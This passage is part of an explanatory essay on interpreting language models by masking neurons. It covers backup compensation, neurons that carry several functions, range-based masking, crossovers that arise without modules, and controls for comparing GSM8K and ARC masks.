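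The fragile units are easy to find. For a given model, the researchers found the same ones with any text longer than ten tokens, in several languages, and after fine-tuning. Anyone running the two-benchmark check could identify them with ordinary text, mask them alone to confirm the collapse, and leave them out of both task masks. Neither benchmark is used to choose these units, so leaving them out avoids the circularity of filtering out shared neurons. If the four drops then separate, the collapse was hiding a real difference between the masks.

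### When other neurons take over

A small drop can be misleading too. McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer while a language model was recalling facts, and found that a later layer partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units and so might make a network less dependent on any one of them.

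Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads in several model families. Later parts of the model usually restored some of the loss, but the amount varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. Such overcorrection might be one reason masking sometimes raises a score.

Those experiments removed attention layers and heads, but more recent work points to something similar among smaller units. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* suggests that when some of the fragile units are missing, the rest partly compensate through shared pathways, which would explain why removing three of the four has so little effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many feed-forward neurons. The model recalls a fact through several paths, and the neurons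 on them generally represent related concepts. Neither result proves that later layers react to a loss, because both could come from spare capacity that was active all along, but the consequence for the two-benchmark check is the same either way.

For example, the GSM8K mask might remove neurons that the model also uses on ARC. If the model can answer ARC questions another way, its ARC score will stay about the same, and the masked neurons will look specific to maths.

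We can detect whether the rest of the network compensates for masked neurons by comparing their direct contribution to the correct answer's logit with how much that logit falls when they are masked. Suppose the neurons directly add 3.0 to the logit on ARC questions. If masking them lowers it by only 0.5, the rest of the network has restored about 2.5. If they directly add almost nothing, the network has little direct contribution to replace, although neurons in early layers could still matter indirectly.

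Another way is to mask the suspected backup as well. Let $G$ be the GSM8K mask and $H$ a second set of neurons, such as those that become more active on ARC once $G$ is gone. The quantity to measure is

$$\Delta(G \cup H) - \Delta(G) - \Delta(H)$$

where each $\Delta$ is a drop in ARC accuracy. If $G$ costs 2 points, $H$ costs 3 and the two together cost 50, the extra 45 points mean that each set was covering for the other. A random set in place of $H$, matched for size and activity, should produce a much smaller excess. Without that control, the excess might only mean that large masks do disproportionate damage.

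Onami and colleagues' results for Llama fit this pattern, since the common units and the other units in a task's mask often seemed able to compensate for each other's loss.

Some claims about specificity hold even when there is backup. If masking doesn't lower the ARC score, the model doesn't need the masked neurons for ARC, at least while the backup is intact, but it may still use them. The extra measurement is therefore needed to claim that these neurons are not involved in science questions, but not to claim that the model can answer science questions without them.

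### Several functions in the same neurons

Masking works on whole neurons, so it can miss specialisation that is spread across them. Imagine a network with two neurons and two signals, $m$ for maths and $s$ for science:

$$a_1 = \frac{m + s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{m - s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Later layers can recover the maths signal exactly, as $(a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Setting $a_1$ to zero changes the recovered signal to $(m - s)/2, which halves the maths and mixes in some science. The science signal is damaged in the same way. Masking $a_2$ instead does equivalent damage, so all four drops are large. Yet the two signals are completely separate. Removing the combination $a_1 + a_2$, rather than either neuron, would eliminate maths and leave science untouched.

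*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* tests this idea on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Each network has 256 units and learns 11 simple tasks. In one task it must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. These two need no common computation. To measure how well they come apart, the researchers use a double dissociation index (DDI), which in the notation used earlier is

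$$\text{DDI} = \max\Big(\min(\Delta_{A \leftarrow A}, \Delta_{B \leftarrow B}) - \max(\Delta_{A \leftarrow B}, \Delta_{B \leftarrow A}),\ 0\Big)$$

This is the stricter index introduced earlier, with negative values set to zero. It approaches 1 when each mask destroys performance on its own task but leaves performance on the other intact.

The share of units specialised for one of the two tasks depended on the networks' activation function. It was 74% with softplus, which is close to zero for negative inputs and rises steadily for positive ones, but only 30% with tanh, which flattens out in both directions.

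| What the researchers removed | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, searching for a better way to assign units to tasks raised the index only to 0.08. The separation became clear when the researchers removed parts other than units.

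An index of zero doesn't rule out a crossover, even before any rotation, so it is weaker evidence against specialisation than it looks. Suppose task A's own mask lowers its score by 30 points and task B's own mask lowers its score by 80, while task B's mask lowers task A's score by 20 and task A's mask lowers task B's by 40. Each task's score drops more under its own mask, which is a crossover, but 30 − 40 is negative, so the index is 0.00. A positive index does guarantee a crossover.

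It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The paper studies several, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and finds that grammar and meaning separate much better after a linear map than under any grouping of units. But it tests this by checking which sentences end up close together, without masking anything. It also uses the model's representation of a sentence, averaged over tokens, rather than feed-forward neurons. Many feed-forward neurons use an activation function shaped more like softplus than tanh, so they may well be closer to the case where single units worked.

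A flexible linear map could also produce a separation that the network doesn't use. The researchers guard against this by measuring the damage on held-out trials. For GSM8K and ARC, I would add a control that applies the same procedure to two random halves of GSM8K. A "double dissociation" between the halves would mean that the method is too flexible to trust.

### Switching off part of a neuron's range

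Another way to handle mixed neurons is to mask them only at certain activation values. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, observed that a unit's activation often clusters around different values for different topics. For each topic, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the unit's activation, and set the activation to zero only when it fell between $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ and $\mu + 2.5\sigma$. Their units were entries in a layer's output vector, and they masked 30% to 50% of these entries in one late layer.

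They tested the method on news stories in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on the category they tried to remove and on the others:

| Model and method | Targeted category | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2, whole units** | 87.1 | 15.5 |
| **GPT-2, ranges only** | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B, whole units** | 93.4 | 66.0 |
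| **Llama-3.2-3B, ranges only** | 93.5 | 48.4 |

Range masking reduced the side effects on other categories without preserving much of the model's performance on the targeted one. In Llama, though, the side effects were still very large. In GPT-2, the model's confidence on the other categories fell more with range masking (22 points) than with whole-unit masking (16 points), even though its accuracy fell less.

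Some of the improvement is built into the method. On a sports story, nearly all the activations fall inside the sports range, so range masking does almost the same thing as ordinary masking. On a business story, fewer activations fall inside that range, so the method removes less. The mask therefore works partly as a sports detector. A fairer control would zero the same proportion of activations on business stories, chosen at random from the same units. If that did as little damage, the gain would come from removing fewer activations, and would be little evidence of where sports and business activations lie within a neuron.

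This matters even more for GSM8K and ARC, because word problems and science questions look different. A range mask could respond to the style of one benchmark and leave the other unaffected for that reason alone.

### How mixed are real neurons?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons in language models mix unrelated concepts less than many interpretability researchers had assumed until recently. Heavy mixing would make the two-benchmark check a poor test of specialisation, since even neatly organised skills would share neurons.

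In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, found that most neurons have either a single kind of role or one that matters overwhelmingly more than the rest, but that some are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning they serve unrelated functions.

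Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output, as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, a neuron can contribute unrelated concepts on different questions. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" when the question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Masking removes the neuron from every question, so a mask selected on a computing quiz could lower the score on a Bible quiz by removing this neuron.

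A neuron can have a single function that several tasks depend on. For example, a neuron that only promotes years could matter for history questions, word problems about someone's age and legal cases. It would be clean by Cammarata's standard but still fail a test of task specificity. If the 2026 findings hold up, when masking the same neurons harms performance on both benchmarks, the cause is less likely to be neurons that mix arbitrary functions and more likely to be single-function neurons that both benchmarks depend on.

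Other results bear on whether neurons are useful units of study, but they don't show how many tasks a neuron serves. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle a model's activity. In one model, Tigges and colleagues could drop the weakest 92% of activations in the selected expert blocks on each pass with only a 2.9% rise in loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applying the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

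For neurons that both benchmarks select, researchers can check this directly by comparing what each neuron responds to and promotes on GSM8K and on ARC. If it promotes numbers on both, the benchmarks share a function. If it does two unrelated things, like the "John" neuron, the damage to both benchmarks from masking it is weak evidence that they need the same skill.

### Crossovers without modules

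A crossover rules out a single resource that both masks deplete, but a network can produce a crossover without having a separate part for each task. In the classic demonstration, *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged an artificial network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. The network had no component dedicated to either concrete words like "table" or abstract words like "truth", but damage to one set of connections impaired its pronunciation of abstract words more, and severe damage to another set impaired its pronunciation of concrete words more.

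This happened because the network represented the meanings of concrete words with more features than those of abstract words. A set of "clean-up" connections used these features to correct errors in its first estimate of a word's meaning, so concrete words could withstand damage elsewhere as long as the clean-up connections worked. Severe damage to those connections removed the support that concrete words relied on most.

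Plaut accepted that the two sets of connections did different things, but he objected to reading the pattern as evidence for one module per kind of word. His conclusion is fairly limited, and people who use double dissociations to find *some* difference in function can accept it.

Bullinaria and Chater (1995) made a stronger reply. They trained small networks on two tasks, damaged them, and argued that double dissociations in networks without modules tend to be artefacts of small size. When a network has few units, losing several can impair one task by chance, but these chance effects should average out in a larger network. Language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, which favours this reply, but *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* shows that a large network can still depend heavily on a few units.

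Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects. The equivalent risk in a language model is easy to calculate. Take two random masks of equal size and call one the "GSM8K mask" and the other the "ARC mask". If the damage they do is roughly normally distributed, and damage to the two benchmarks has a correlation of $\rho$ across random masks, the chance of a crossover in the expected direction is

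$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

The chance of such a crossover is 25% with no correlation, about 10% with a correlation of 0.8, and still 5% at 0.95. The gaps would usually be small, but with thousands of questions they could still be statistically significant. A larger test set can't fix this, because the masks really differ in their effects on those two benchmarks. Researchers should therefore compare the size of their crossover with the sizes of those from many pairs of random masks that do about as much damage overall.

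That control accounts for dissociations that arise by chance, but not for Plaut's main example, which was systematic. Parts of that network differed in how they handled rich and sparse meanings, and the two kinds of word also differed in how rich their meanings were. GSM8K and ARC likewise differ in many ways besides subject, including answer length, the number of digits in the text and how much of the answer is already in the question.

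To find out which difference matters, one could pool both benchmarks, divide the questions by whether they need long working, and compare the two masks within each group. If the GSM8K mask does more damage to all long problems, including the science ones, the crossover reflects length. If it does more damage to maths problems of every length, the case for maths neurons is stronger. This test requires enough long science questions and short maths questions, and researchers may have to write some.

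### Shared skill or shared support

When masking the same neurons lowers scores on two benchmarks, the benchmarks might share a skill such as arithmetic. Or they might share only a need for general abilities, such as reading the question, following instructions and putting the answer in the right form. Both explanations can predict exactly the same drops.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* contains an example of the problem, although the paper doesn't present it this way and removes features rather than neurons. Before any features were removed, Gemma 2 2B correctly answered all the short questions about countries, translation and verbs. Removing the components for verb questions, such as those asking for a past tense or an antonym, lowered accuracy to 63% on other verb questions, 64% on translation and 73% on country facts.

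A shared language skill could explain the translation result, since translating "red" and forming a past tense both involve knowledge of words. But removing the verb components also lowered the score for naming a country's currency by 27 points, and that task requires no verb forms. Perhaps some of the verb components help the model answer any short question. The components for country facts don't seem to include any of these, since removing them left accuracy on verbs at 100%.

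The country questions act here as a third task with a similar format and none of the skill. The same approach would work for GSM8K and ARC. Suppose the GSM8K mask lowers performance on ARC questions that involve a calculation. The third task should have a short scientific passage, four options and a letter as the answer, just as those questions do, but the passage should state the answer outright. These invented chance-corrected drops show what each explanation predicts under the GSM8K mask:

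| | GSM8K | ARC questions with a calculation | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared arithmetic** | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| **Shared support only** | 60% | 35% | 35% |

The first two columns are identical, so no analysis of those scores alone could choose between the explanations.

In practice the answer will often be a mixture, and a set of four small tasks can estimate how much each part contributes. Two of them involve a story and two don't, and one of each pair requires a calculation. Here are invented drops under the GSM8K mask:

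| | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| **Calculation** | Solve a word problem: 60% | Work out 17 + 25: 20% |
| **No calculation** | Find a number in the story: 45% | Copy a number: 5% |

Adding a story raises the drop by 40 points whether or not there is a calculation, and adding a calculation raises it by 15. The mask in this example mainly damages reading, even though it came from a maths benchmark and lowers performance on plain sums. In real results, the two effects won't add together so exactly. If adding a calculation raises the drop much more when there is also a story, the mask may have damaged whatever turns a story into a sum.

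A third task is useful only if a masked model can fail it. Finding a stated number is easy, so a model might still do it after losing reading ability that a harder task would require. The passages should therefore be long enough that the intact model makes some mistakes. Researchers should also select a mask on the third task itself and confirm that it lowers the score. If only a general collapse lowers that score, an unchanged score under the GSM8K mask means very little.

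The third task's answers should also be about as long as GSM8K solutions, since the mask may disrupt long answers in general. Asking the model to copy out each relevant sentence before answering would make the lengths similar without adding maths.
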